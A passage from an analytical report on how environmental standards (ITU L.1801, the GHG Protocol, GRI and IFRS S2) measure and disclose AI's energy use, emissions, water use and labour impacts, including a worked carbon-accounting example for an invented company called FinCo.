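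The Coalition for Sustainable AI is more cautious. It wants every assessment to describe indirect effects at least in words, justify any decision to leave out numbers, and keep indirect effects separate from the AI's own footprint. Under the last rule, the company in the example couldn't report minus 9 tonnes as its coding assistant's footprint. It would have to report the 10 tonnes as well.

### Coordination, and the gaps that remain

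In October 2024, experts from ISO, the ITU and IEEE met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris to keep their organisations from producing contradictory methods. France's environment ministry led the initiative. The experts held four working meetings, which the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Global approach of standardization for AI environmental sustainability* describes, and published a first roadmap in February 2025 and an update in February 2026.

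The roadmap lists who is working on what, and its contributors say they intend to avoid duplication and conflict, but it can't make a committee change its text. Committees also keep in touch directly. The L.1801 team had formal links with P7100 and with the European and ISO/IEC committees for AI.

The update lists nine documents and projects under methods for assessing AI's environmental impact, but not SCI for AI, which the Green Software Foundation had already ratified. It does include the parent SCI specification, under software, because that is an ISO standard. The foundation planned to submit the AI version to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, and later spoke of submitting it by the end of the year. If ISO adopted it unchanged, the disagreement between SCI for AI and L.1801 over electricity would be between two of the organisations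 that the roadmap is meant to coordinate.

The roadmap identifies seven areas that need more work:

1. common indicators and a reporting framework
2. methods for assessing direct impacts
3. best practices for reducing them
4. management systems that help an organisation decide whether to start, keep or retire an AI system
5. methods for assessing indirect effects
6. new indicators, such as noise and biodiversity
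7. standards for what developers, policymakers and the public should know about AI's environmental impact

The first two are still on the list, although L.1801 was already in force. For example, L.1801 covers a single system and doesn't cover how to add up AI's impact across a city or country. The ITU plans separate guidelines for that in 2027, along with guidance on scoring AI systems.

The roadmap is also stricter than L.1801 about which stages an assessment covers. It says that an assessment should include the entire life cycle and the model's ancestry, including any distillation, while L.1801 lets analysts choose some of the stages. But the roadmap is more lenient about which impacts to measure. Because energy data are the easiest to get, it accepts that assessments could start with greenhouse gases alone. Water and materials would follow "in the longer term", too late to inform a town's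 decision on a data centre this year.

Better methods won't be enough if providers withhold the data. The roadmap lists industry reluctance, cost and the lack of enforcement among the reasons a published standard may go unused. It encourages companies to share the embodied emissions of common hardware and foundation models.

### Why the committees are slow

L.1801 took 19 months to develop, while Google's figures show a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over 12 months. Changes in efficiency don't make a standard obsolete, because the same formula works for efficient and wasteful models, but a standard falls behind when the technology does something the standard wasn't designed to cover.

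The two technical reports were also late, ISO/IEC TR 20226 by seven months and TR 18145 by six. TR 18145 appeared in February 2025, eight months after the EU adopted the AI Act, but still describes the Act as "upcoming" and "in its current draft".

One reason for the delays is that few people understand both AI and environmental assessment, as the roadmap acknowledges. The same experts therefore work on several of the documents. Susanna Kallio of Nokia, for example, was an editor of L.1801, contributed to the roadmap, and co-wrote the 2024 paper from which L.1801 takes its mapping of AI phases to LCA stages.

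Consensus also takes time. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), explains that before CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, they hold a public enquiry in which anyone with an interest from a member country can comment, even if they don't belong to a standards body. The committee then has to deal with every comment.

Other priorities can also delay environmental standards. On 30 September 2025 the European bodies' technical board stopped registering new AI projects that weren't directly linked to the standards the EU had requested for its AI Act, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A new environmental proposal made a week later would have had to wait. The frugal AI project officially began on the day registration stopped, according to DIN's records, although people had been working on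 it since autumn 2024.

The Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?* reports that the foundation's standard went from proposal to ratification in only 11 months. More than 20 organisations took part, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. A smaller group can agree faster, but this one includes companies that the score will rate. A slower process gives unions and environmental groups more chance to object, and regulators may trust the result more.

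Agents are the most obvious case of technology developing faster than the standards. L.1801 requires analysts to state whether an assessment includes several AI systems, and notes that this "may become very complex" with agents. The foundation's 2025 report gives the example of a person whose AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, and another AI agent answers. A direct link between the two booking systems would book the table with far less computing. Neither document settles whether the diner or the restaurant should count the emissions from the agent that answers.

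## Putting AI use into a company's carbon accounts

When an AI agent answers a restaurant's phone, both the company that runs the agent and the restaurant that pays for it should count the emissions under the GHG Protocol, but in different scopes. A company's first step in accounting for AI is therefore to work out its place in the supply chain.

Other frameworks build on the same rules. IFRS S2, the climate standard for investors, requires companies to measure emissions using the Protocol's Corporate Standard. Over 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or plan to, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). The Global Reporting Initiative's (GRI) standards also draw on the Protocol, and GRI attends the Protocol's standards board as a non-voting observer.

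### One tonne in five sets of accounts

Suppose a gas-fired power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide while generating electricity for a data centre. The data centre runs a language model for FinCo, an invented financial company:

| Company | Its part in the chain | Where the tonne appears |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | Burns the gas | Scope 1 |
| Cloud company | Buys the electricity and runs the servers | Scope 2 |
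| Model developer | Rents the servers | Scope 3, normally purchased services |
| FinCo | Buys the AI service | Scope 3, purchased services |
| FinCo's business client | Buys financial services from FinCo | Scope 3, purchased services |

According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting*, no two companies should report the same emissions as Scope 1, or the same emissions as Scope 2, but many can report the same emissions as Scope 3. Adding up the Scope 2 emissions of all data-centre operators therefore gives a fairly good total for emissions from the electricity they buy, while adding up their customers' Scope 3 emissions would count much of that total several times.

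The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but makes Scope 3 optional. If FinCo ran an open model on its own servers, it would have to report the emissions from the electricity they used. If it switched to a provider's service, those emissions would fall under Scope 3, and FinCo could leave them out even if the service used more electricity.

The scopes also differ in timing. A provider that trains a model in its own data centre counts the electricity in Scope 2 that year. Its customers count their shares of the training when they use the model, perhaps two years later. Scope 3 often combines emissions from past, present and future years, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, so a customer's Scope 3 total for 2026 isn't the amount its suppliers emitted that year.

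### Three ways to calculate FinCo's emissions

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* is the source of the FinCo example and works through FinCo's accounts in detail. The lead author and five of the seven contributors work for Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software. The paper proposes three tiers of calculation, based on how much a company has spent on AI, how much AI it has used, or what its provider discloses.

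FinCo spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, which it uses for office work and a customer chatbot. It buys 13.2 billion input tokens at $2.50 per million and 4.4 billion output tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $99,000, close to the invoiced amount.

#### From spending

The first tier needs only the invoice:

emissions = dollars spent × emissions per dollar

The paper uses a factor of 0.134 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar, so FinCo's emissions are 13.4 tonnes. The factor comes from an input-output model, which estimates the emissions behind a dollar of each industry's sales from data on what industries buy from each other. It covers the whole US data processing and hosting industry, including cheap web hosting, and the underlying data are often two to five years old. The factor is in 2023 dollars, but the example doesn't adjust the invoice for inflation.

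This method can't distinguish a high price from high electricity use. If the provider halved its prices, FinCo's reported emissions would halve. They wouldn't change if FinCo moved its work to a region with cleaner power at the same price. The paper suggests that a factor based on AI prices and energy use would be better, but it would still be an average over very different models.

#### From tokens

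The second tier starts from the number of tokens:

electricity = (input tokens × energy per input token + output tokens × energy per output token) × PUE

operating emissions = electricity × carbon intensity of the grid + tokens × hardware emissions per token

training emissions = tokens × training emissions per token

The simple version uses one energy figure for all tokens, 0.80 watt-hours per 1,000. For 17.6 billion tokens, this gives 14,080 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.45, to include the data centre's cooling and other overhead, raises the total to 20,416 kilowatt-hours. At the US average of 341 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 7.0 tonnes.

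The detailed version uses 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens. FinCo has three times as many input tokens as output tokens, so input and output each use 4,224 kilowatt-hours. Overhead raises the total from 8,448 to 12,250 kilowatt-hours. Generating this electricity emits 3.5 tonnes at 282 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the eastern US grid region in the example. The paper also gives a market-based result of 1.7 tonnes, which assumes that clean-power contracts cover half of the provider's electricity.

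#### From the provider's figures

In the third tier, the customer multiplies its use by the provider's figure for energy or emissions per unit of use. FinCo's provider hasn't published one, so this example uses Google's figures for a median Gemini prompt, which are 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. At an assumed 500 tokens per prompt, FinCo's use equals 35.2 million prompts and 8,448 kilowatt-hours. The resulting emissions are 2.4 tonnes on the eastern US grid, or 1.1 tonnes using Google's market-based figure.

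### Checking the published results

The paper's totals are higher than the emissions from electricity. The formulas allow most of the difference to be traced:

| Method | Published total, tonnes | Electricity | Assumed training | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 13.4 | Not separated | Not separated | – |
| Tokens, simple | 9.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Tokens, detailed, location-based | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
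| Tokens, detailed, market-based | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Provider, location-based | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Provider, market-based | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Every total except the first includes about 1.8 tonnes for training, calculated at 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. The paper recommends reporting training on a separate line because the estimate is so uncertain, but includes it in these totals. Training makes up more than half of the total in the last row, although Google's figures exclude it.

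The remainder is presumably hardware. The paper's default of 0.017 kilograms per million tokens would give 0.3 tonnes in every row, so the published totals don't follow the formula exactly. The last row may also count hardware twice, since Google's 0.03 grams already includes it.

#### Is the overhead counted twice?

The detailed calculation counts the data centre's overhead twice. Its energy factors come from the same Gemini figure, which already includes cooling and power losses. For a prompt with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens, the factors of 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens give exactly the Gemini figure of 0.24 watt-hours. The paper nevertheless labels these factors as excluding overhead and multiplies them by 1.45 to add it.

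The correction depends on where FinCo's model runs. If the data centre is as efficient as Google's, the analyst needs no multiplier, and the location-based total falls from 5.4 to 4.3 tonnes. If its PUE is 1.45, the analyst should divide the figure by Google's 1.09 to remove the overhead it already includes, then multiply by 1.45, which brings the total to 5.1 tonnes. The simple calculation has the same problem, because the estimates behind its 0.80 watt-hours also include overhead.

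The double counting also explains why the provider tier looks more precise than it is. Both the detailed and the provider calculations start from 8,448 kilowatt-hours, based on one Google measurement, and the provider calculation adds no new information about FinCo's own provider. The location-based total falls from 5.4 to 4.5 tonnes mainly because the provider calculation doesn't multiply by 1.45.

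Both calculations also assume 500 tokens per prompt, since Google doesn't disclose the length. If the median prompt had 250 tokens, FinCo's estimated electricity use would double. Because the Gemini figure is a median, it could be far too low for a company that runs many long jobs.

#### How much training to add

The 1.8-tonne figure depends on the paper's guess of 100 trillion lifetime tokens. With 10 trillion, FinCo's training emissions would be 17.6 tonnes, or 83% of a total of 21.2 tonnes. With 1,000 trillion, they would be 0.2 tonnes, or 5% of a total of 3.8 tonnes.

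The spending-based estimate of 13.4 tonnes looks like an overestimate next to 5.4 tonnes, but it would be an underestimate next to 21.2. If the provider had charged less than about $40,000 for the same tokens, as could happen with a heavily subsidised subscription, the spending method would have given less than 5.4 tonnes.

The paper also has more cautious defaults for customers who know nothing about their provider. These defaults assume more electricity per token, a PUE of 1.56 and five times as much training per token. For FinCo, they give about 19 tonnes, which is more than the spending method gives. So a company with better data on its own use won't necessarily get a lower estimate, and it may get a higher one if it can't identify its provider.

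With the overhead corrected, FinCo could defend a location-based figure of about 2.7 to 3.5 tonnes for electricity and hardware, if it accepts the Gemini figure as a fair guide to its own provider. Training should go on a separate line, with a range of 0.2 to 17.6 tonnes. That range is too wide to help much in setting a target, but a single total of 5.4 tonnes would hide the uncertainty.

#### Changing methods, and using market-based figures

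A company that moves from the first tier to the second could also appear to have cut its emissions. If FinCo reported 13.4 tonnes last year and 5.4 this year for the same use, the 60% reduction would be due entirely to the new method. According to the paper, companies may have to recalculate earlier years, though such corrections should matter less as AI use grows rapidly. But a company that wants to know how fast its AI use is growing would still need them.

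The market-based results may not be allowed in Scope 3, because the GHG Protocol says its current standards don't let companies use approaches like the market-based electricity method to calculate those emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting both figures anyway, so that customers have a reason to choose providers that buy clean power. But it warns that a provider could assign all its clean power to its AI service, which would then appear to have almost no emissions even though the provider hadn't bought any more clean power. To prevent this, the paper asks providers to divide clean power among their services in proportion to electricity use.

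### What customers can find out about their own use

FinCo knows exactly how many tokens it bought because its software calls the model through a programming interface (API), and the provider bills it by the token. Many companies have less information, depending on how they reach the model:

| Channel | Examples | What the customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and office assistants | ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Credits or numbers of interactions; often no tokens |
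| Coding tools | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Tokens from some vendors only |
| The developer's own API | Direct calls to a model | Tokens, cached tokens and model; little about region |
| A cloud company's API | Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI | Usage and region, in the cloud company's monitoring tools |
| The customer's own servers | Llama, Mistral's open models | Whatever the customer chooses to measure |

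A company can have usage data of three different qualities for the same model, because staff may use it through a chat subscription, programmers through a coding tool and the company's own software through an API. If the company uses the model through a cloud provider, the model's developer can't see the traffic and so can't supply usage data.

AI features built into other business software are even harder to account for. A sales program may summarise every customer's emails without the AI appearing separately on the invoice. The paper includes such features in its definition of corporate AI use but doesn't give them a separate channel.

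The paper recommends that customers without token counts start with their spending. It suggests that reconstructing the counts may not be worthwhile when a provider charges a flat fee, because such use may be only a small part of the supplier's emissions. That seems reasonable for an occasional chat, but less so for a coding agent that runs all day on a fixed subscription.

Companies also need to avoid counting the same service twice in their accounts. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Scope 3 categories are meant not to overlap within one company. If FinCo already applies a spending factor to its whole technology budget, it has to subtract the $100,000 from that budget before adding a token-based estimate.

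#### Cloud carbon dashboards

The three largest cloud companies give customers dashboards of the emissions from their cloud use. None of them gives a figure per token:

- **Amazon** launched its Sustainability Console in April 2026. It covers all three scopes, broken down by service and region, and an outside firm has verified it. But Amazon's published method doesn't treat Bedrock, its service for reaching AI models, as a separate line.
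- **Microsoft's** Emissions Impact Dashboard likewise has no separate line for Azure OpenAI.
- **Google's** Carbon Footprint tool covers all three scopes by project, region and service. It uses one allocation rule for all the products it covers, with no special step for AI, and leaves out training.

A customer that wants to know its AI emissions therefore has to divide up a monthly total. If the dashboard shows 50 tonnes, and AI accounts for 20% of the customer's bill but 60% of its processor time, its AI emissions are 10 tonnes based on cost and 30 tonnes based on processor time. Processor time is the better guide to electricity use, but an hour on an AI accelerator uses far more electricity than an hour on an ordinary processor, so even 30 tonnes could be too low.

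The dashboards are still useful to a company that wants to report its whole cloud footprint, which doesn't require separating out AI. They are much less useful for choosing between two models, because both are counted in the same total.

### The revision of the Scope 3 rules

The Scope 3 Standard dates from 2011, long before companies bought language models by the token. A 65-member working group is revising it, and the GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) sets out the group's proposals as of March. Several would affect how companies report their AI use, although none is specifically about AI.

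The first would split reported Scope 3 emissions by the type of data behind them, with spending-based estimates identified as such. A reader could then distinguish FinCo's 13.4 tonnes from a figure based on measured use. In a vote, 80% of the working group supported the split. But the options under discussion include an "unclassified" group for companies unable or unwilling to separate their data, and a company could put all its Scope 3 emissions there.

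Companies would also have to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. To show that they had left out no more than 5%, they would have to estimate the full total, but they could use rough methods even if they had better data. Suppose FinCo's other Scope 3 emissions are 190 tonnes. Its choice of method could then decide whether it has to report AI. An estimate of 13.4 tonnes for AI would be 6.6% of the total, so FinCo would have to report it. An estimate of 5.4 tonnes would be 2.8%, so FinCo could leave it out if it excluded little else.

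A related proposal would make Scope 3 reporting compulsory for any company that claims to follow the Corporate Standard. A company that moved its AI from its own servers to a provider would then still have to report the emissions, unless they fell within the 5%.

#### Dividing up a supplier's total

At present, a customer can count a share of a supplier's total emissions, for instance in proportion to what it spent with that supplier. The draft would allow this only for suppliers whose emissions are fairly uniform across the business. A customer couldn't estimate its Gemini emissions from Google's company-wide total, because that total also covers advertising, video and Google's other businesses. It would need data more specific to the product or, failing that, an industry average.

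It is less clear how the rule would apply to a company that only develops AI. The working group hasn't yet defined "uniform supplier", and a developer that sells both short text answers and generated video may not qualify. The draft has an exception for emissions that don't belong to any one product, such as those from research and development. If failed training runs and early experiments count as research, a developer's customers could be assigned a share of the resulting emissions from its company-wide figures. Per-token estimates often omit these emissions, so the exception could matter more for AI than for most industries.

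The group also proposes a new category for activities that a company earns money from but doesn't buy, sell or own, including licensing. A developer that licenses its model to others could use this category to report the emissions from running the model. Reporting on licensing would be optional. The category would probably not cover a developer that gives its model away, because it earns no licence income.

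#### What is still open

The working group has not decided whether to limit or remove the spending-based method, according to the GHG Protocol's July 2026 plan. Removing it would improve the data from companies that can count tokens, but a company whose staff use AI through flat-fee subscriptions might have no other way to make an estimate. Other topics in the plan include more precise allocation rules and whether companies should spread over several years the emissions from equipment they buy.

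All of this is draft text that the standards board hasn't approved. In its *Phase 1 Progress Update* (December 2025), the GHG Protocol promised a full draft of the revised Corporate Standard by mid-2026. The merger with ISO's standard has since delayed publication to the end of 2028, so companies will prepare at least two more years of accounts under the 2011 rules.

The final standard is unlikely to include a method for AI. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports a proposal to develop specifications for software, including cloud and AI services. But the GHG Protocol's plan excludes both industry-specific guidance and the development of emission factors, so emissions figures per token will have to come from elsewhere.

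## What the GRI Standards capture

The GHG Protocol covers only greenhouse gases. The GRI Standards also cover water, waste, land, workers, neighbours and customers, so an AI provider could use them to report on more of its effects. Companies that report with GRI make up 62% of the world's stock-market value, according to Eco News' *GRI is top choice for sustainability reporting worldwide* (2026).

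### From impacts to disclosures

A company first lists its effects on the economy, the environment and people, then decides which are most significant. The significance of a harmful effect depends on how severe and how likely it is. The subjects the company selects, such as energy or forced labour, become its material topics.

Most topics have their own standard with a set of questions, which GRI calls disclosures. A provider that considers energy a material topic, for example, has to report the energy disclosures relevant to its impacts. GRI also has universal standards, which apply to every company, and sector standards, which list the topics likely to be material in one industry.

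The company then publishes a content index, a table showing where readers can find each answer. If it can't give an answer, for instance because the information is confidential, it has to say so in the index and explain why, but it can still claim to report "in accordance with" the GRI Standards. A company that doesn't want to meet all the requirements can make the weaker claim of reporting "with reference to" the Standards and choose which disclosures to use.

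### Energy and climate

Two new standards, GRI 102 on climate change and GRI 103 on energy, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to BDO's *GRI updates on Biodiversity, Climate Change and Energy*. Under GRI 102, a provider reports its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. It must also disclose how its plans to cut them affect workers, Indigenous people and nature, as Trellis' *New GRI standards require deeper disclosure* explains. For example, a provider that plans to switch from gas to solar power might have to disclose the effect on people who farm the land needed for the panels. Readers still couldn't tell how much of the provider's emissions came from AI.

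Under GRI 103 (GRI, 2025), a company reports the fuel it burns, the electricity it buys, the renewable power it generates for itself and the energy it sells. It has to separate renewable from non-renewable energy and say whether it used certificates or contracts to do so.

A company reporting under the GRI Standards also has to say which activities used its fuel and its own renewable power, but not which used the electricity it bought. A provider that burns gas in its own turbines would therefore have to list the activities that used the gas, while one that buys the same amount of power from the grid would not have to list what used it. The provider with turbines could still list "data centres" as a single activity. Breakdowns by business unit, facility or country are optional.

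GRI 103 is stricter about the supply chain than the GHG Protocol's current Corporate Standard, because it requires companies to report significant energy use by their suppliers and customers. According to its guidance, outsourcing work that others in the industry normally do themselves is one sign that the energy use is significant. A model developer that rents its servers would therefore find it hard to justify leaving out the servers' electricity use, though it could report an estimate.

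### Two terawatt-hours and a trillion requests

Suppose a company reports that it used 2 TWh of electricity in a year, and has announced elsewhere that it served a trillion AI requests. If AI accounted for 10% of the electricity, each request used an average of 0.2 watt-hours. If AI accounted for 60%, the average was 1.2 watt-hours. The first figure is close to Google's for a median Gemini prompt and the second is about five times Google's, but the company's GRI report could be identical in both cases.

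Training adds to the uncertainty. If half of AI's 1.2 TWh went into developing new models, answering a request used only 0.6 watt-hours. The company's total can also stay flat while AI's use grows. If the company sold a large business unrelated to AI, the total could stay at 2 TWh while AI's share rose from 10% to 60%, which would mean AI was using six times as much electricity as before.

GRI 103 also requires an energy intensity ratio, but the company chooses what to divide its energy use by. If this company had revenue of $100 billion, it could report 20 watt-hours per dollar of revenue. If its electricity use then grew by 30% and its revenue by 40%, the ratio would fall by 7%, but neither the ratio nor its fall would help anyone judge the sustainability of the company's AI.

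The company could instead divide its energy use by AI requests or tokens. GRI advises companies to choose a denominator that suits their industry and fits its current standards, and the Green Software Foundation's SCI for AI already uses tokens. GRI 103 requires the company to publish the energy figure used in the ratio, and advises it to use the same boundary for the numerator and denominator. If the company followed that advice and reported energy per request, it would have to reveal whether its AI used 0.2 or 1.2 TWh. But a provider that wants to keep AI's share of its energy use private can divide by revenue.

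Reported energy savings can also mislead, because a company can measure them against either an earlier year's consumption or a projection of what it would have used without savings measures. Suppose this company used 1.5 TWh last year, projected 2.5 TWh for this year and used 2 TWh. It could report a reduction of 0.5 TWh, although its consumption had risen by a third. It would have to state its baseline and explain the choice, so a careful reader could spot the increase.

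The previous energy standard, from GRI (2016), had a separate disclosure on reducing the energy that products and services need. This was the closest GRI came to asking about the efficiency of an individual model. GRI 103 makes reporting such reductions optional.

### Water, land and waste

GRI 303, the water standard, requires companies to report water withdrawn and water consumed separately, which avoids one of the main sources of confusion in data-centre figures. It also requires separate totals for areas where water is scarce. But a provider with three data centres in dry regions can report one combined figure for them, because GRI only recommends reporting each site. Reporting water used by suppliers, such as power stations, is also only recommended.

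The biodiversity standard, GRI 101, asks for more detail about location, requiring a company to give the location and size of the sites where it does the most damage to nature. If activities at one of these sites could exhaust natural resources, the company also has to report how much water it withdraws and consumes there. A data centre's water use might therefore appear under biodiversity instead of water, but only if the provider considers the site one of its most damaging. A provider could reasonably decide that a data centre on an old industrial estate does too little damage to nature to count, even if it puts a heavy strain on the local town's water supply.

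Under GRI 101, organizations also report which products and services in their supply chains do the most damage to biodiversity, and in which countries. For an AI provider, this could include metals mined for servers. Readers would learn the type of product and the country, but not necessarily which mine supplied the metal or how much of it went into AI hardware.

Under GRI 306, a company reports how many tonnes of waste it generated, what the waste consisted of, and how much it recycled or sent for disposal. A provider that started replacing its accelerators every three years instead of every six would probably report more electronic waste. A reader couldn't tell whether AI had caused the increase, or how old the discarded machines were. If the provider rented its servers, the waste would normally appear in the cloud company's figures.

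The Global Sustainability Standards Board, which sets the GRI Standards, plans to revise the water and waste standards after it finishes its current projects. But work on its priorities cannot start until they are fully funded, according to GRI's *Draft GSSB Work Program 2026-2028* (2026).

### Workers, neighbours and customers

The social standards now in force rely more on counts and descriptions:

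| Standard | What an AI provider would state | What a reader still couldn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| GRI 414, suppliers' social impacts | Share of new suppliers screened; number with serious problems, what the problems were, and how many suppliers agreed to improve | Data workers' pay and hours, or which suppliers employ them |
| GRI 408 and 409, child and forced labour | Types of operations and suppliers at significant risk, or the countries they are in; measures taken | How many people are affected |
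| GRI 413, local communities | Share of sites with community programmes; where its operations harm local people, and how | Noise levels, or the effect on household bills |
| GRI 418, customer privacy | Complaints about privacy; leaks, thefts and losses of customer data | Whose data trained the model, and whether it can reveal them |

The share of suppliers screened is a weak guide to working conditions. A provider that sent a questionnaire to every new labelling company could report 100%, even if none of them paid workers for the time between tasks. The percentage also leaves out suppliers the provider has used for years. Because the provider doesn't have to name its suppliers, readers can't look up their Fairwork scores.

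The GRI standard on customer privacy doesn't cover many of the people whose writing or photographs help to train a model, because they have never been the provider's customers.

GRI is revising its labour standards. The last four drafts cover child labour, forced labour, freedom of association, and "workers in business relationships", which will be the new name for GRI 414, according to FM Business Daily. ESG Today's *GRI Releases New Draft Standards for Workforce Human Rights Disclosure Standards* reports that the drafts would require more detail on incidents and on how companies prevent and remedy them. GRI's *Schedule of Standards projects* lists the release of the full set for August 2027 and board approval of a noise pollution standard for the third quarter of 2027. The noise standard could fill one of the gaps for people living near data centres.

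GRI 106, a new labour standard on significant changes for workers, could cover job cuts caused by AI. GRI's standards board approved it in June 2026 but held back its formal publication until 2027. Members discussed how much companies should report about contractors, agency workers and freelancers, according to GRI's *GSSB summary of the virtual call held on 1-2 June 2026* (2026). This matters for AI because many data workers are contractors.

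### GRI's own list of gaps

In December 2024 GRI published *The Impacts of Digitalization*, Ozdemir and Perez Ludena's study of how well its standards cover digital technology. They reviewed 26 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and assessed the relevant GRI standards one by one. They concluded that the environmental standards were robust, and that the revisions then under way could cover the effects on jobs and the economy. They found the largest gaps in data privacy, cybersecurity and the use of AI.

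GRI 418 has only one disclosure, on complaints and lost data, and doesn't require companies to report how they prevent breaches. Ozdemir and Perez Ludena point out that companies complying with the GDPR already have to do more than this. GRI's security standard covers human rights training for security guards, but not defences against cyberattacks. Its diversity standard can apply to a biased hiring algorithm, but not to one that unfairly refuses people loans. The study recommends new disclosures on the development and use of AI.

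The study's favourable view of the environmental standards is less convincing for AI providers, because it mainly covered companies that adopt digital technology and left the design and development of that technology for separate research. A company-wide energy total may be enough for a bank that uses a little AI, but if the company with 2 TWh reports only that total, readers can't tell whether AI used a tenth of the electricity or most of it.

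Harm from a model's answers is even harder to fit into the standards. GRI 416, on customers' health and safety, covers cases where a company's products broke regulations or voluntary codes. If a chatbot gave a thousand people dangerous medical advice without breaking any regulation or code, the company would have no such case to report. No disclosure covers how often a model gives harmful answers.

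The company could make harmful answers a material topic anyway. GRI's general disclosure 3-3 applies to every material topic, including those without their own standard. The company describes its impacts, what it is doing about them and how it measures progress, and it can choose its own indicators. A provider could publish error rates for different groups of users, or energy per token for each model. But another provider could choose different indicators, so the results might not be comparable.

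A dedicated standard would solve this problem if it specified the indicators. The draft work programme identifies the lack of a standard on AI, algorithmic decisions, data privacy and data security as a gap, and proposes to revise GRI 418 in the same project. GRI can't begin this project either until it has raised all the money.

### Who decides what is material?

Critics of GRI often object that companies choose their own material topics. An AI provider could decide that energy is material but working conditions at its labelling suppliers are not. It then wouldn't have to report any of the disclosures on suppliers. It would have to explain how it chose its topics, but GRI doesn't check whether the choice was reasonable.

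GRI's main answer to this problem is its sector standards. A company that reports in accordance with GRI must use the standard for its sector if one exists. If it decides that a topic on the sector's list isn't material, it has to explain why. If a standard for AI providers listed data workers' conditions, it would be harder for a provider to leave them out unnoticed.

GRI has no sector standard for AI. It has published sector standards for oil and gas, coal, mining, and agriculture and fishing, and has been working on others for finance and textiles. GRI's *Item 08* (2026), its latest list of planned sectors, has no entry for AI or data centres. AI's supply chain would be split among several sectors. Chip makers come under electronics, model developers probably under software, and data-labelling companies probably under commercial services, which includes outsourcing. None of these three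 sectors has a standard yet.

At its current pace, GRI would need about 18 years to write full standards for 30 more sectors, according to GRI's *Item 09* (2025). It therefore plans shorter "compact" standards, which would list a sector's likely material topics without specifying the disclosures for each. It would develop them in groups of related sectors, at about 17 months per group. Software and electronics are candidates, but GRI's *Item 07* (2026) gives no start date for the work.

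The same proposal warns that new standards could lead some companies to switch to the weaker claim of reporting "with reference to" GRI, or to stop reporting. This limits how far GRI can restrict companies' choices, because a provider that objected to a demanding AI standard could stop using it wherever the law allowed. For now, critics are largely right about AI, because the sector standard that would narrow providers' choice of topics hasn't been written.

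### Working with the IFRS Foundation

GRI's standards are for anyone interested in a company's impacts, while the IFRS Foundation's sustainability standards are for investors and lenders. The two organisations agreed in 2022 to make their standards complementary and in 2024 to try working together on biodiversity, according to GRI's *The evolution of the global corporate reporting system* (2025).

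Cooperation has gone furthest on emissions. According to BDO, if a company follows the GHG Protocol, the Scope 1, 2 and 3 figures it prepares for the IFRS climate standard also meet GRI's requirements. An AI provider therefore needs only one set of emissions figures. ESG Post reports that the organisations issued a joint statement in May 2026 to streamline reporting. GRI published another paper this month on why reporting needs both impact and financial materiality, according to Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026).

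GRI also argues that many, if not all, of a company's most significant impacts eventually affect its finances. If so, investors should care about GRI reports too. The claim seems plausible for a data centre that uses scarce water, since the town may refuse to let the company expand. It is less plausible for the treatment of data workers. If a labelling company doesn't pay workers for the time between tasks, its client may get a lower price, and the client may never bear any cost unless a journalist or a court takes up the case.

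GRI has approved a project to explain how impacts turn into financial risks, and its draft work programme calls the project a strategic priority. But GRI staff told the board that they would have to reconsider it for lack of funding, according to the *Summary of the GSSB meeting held on 11 December 2025*.

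## What the IFRS standards capture

The IFRS sustainability standards use financial materiality, so a client normally has no need to report its data-labelling supplier's low pay if that pay never costs the client anything. But electricity prices, water permits and slow grid connections can all affect an AI provider's finances, so investors may still learn a good deal about the provider's use of resources.

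### What S1 and S2 require

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation created in 2021, issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 sets general rules for all sustainability matters, and IFRS S2 covers climate.

The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires a company to report the climate risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its "cash flows, its access to finance or cost of capital". The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders demand. Suppose a drought makes lenders nervous about a provider's data centres, and they charge it half a percentage point more interest. On $40 billion of debt, the provider would pay another $200 million a year, so it could have to report the drought risk even if every data centre kept running.

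Under S1, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. S1 sets no threshold in dollars or tonnes, and a company can omit immaterial information even where S2 specifically requires it.

Companies that consider climate material have to report Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. For Scope 2, they must report the location-based figure and may add the market-based one, but they must also describe their power contracts if investors need to know about them. The invented data centre with 100 GWh of certificates would therefore have to report 40,000 tonnes and couldn't publish only its market-based figure of zero. L.1801, by contrast, gives preference to market-based figures.

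With Scope 3 reporting compulsory, FinCo would still have to report its AI emissions if it moved a model from its own servers to a provider's. S2 refers to the 2004 edition of the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard and the 2011 edition of its Scope 3 Standard, so the Protocol's revised rules won't apply to IFRS reports until the ISSB amends S2.

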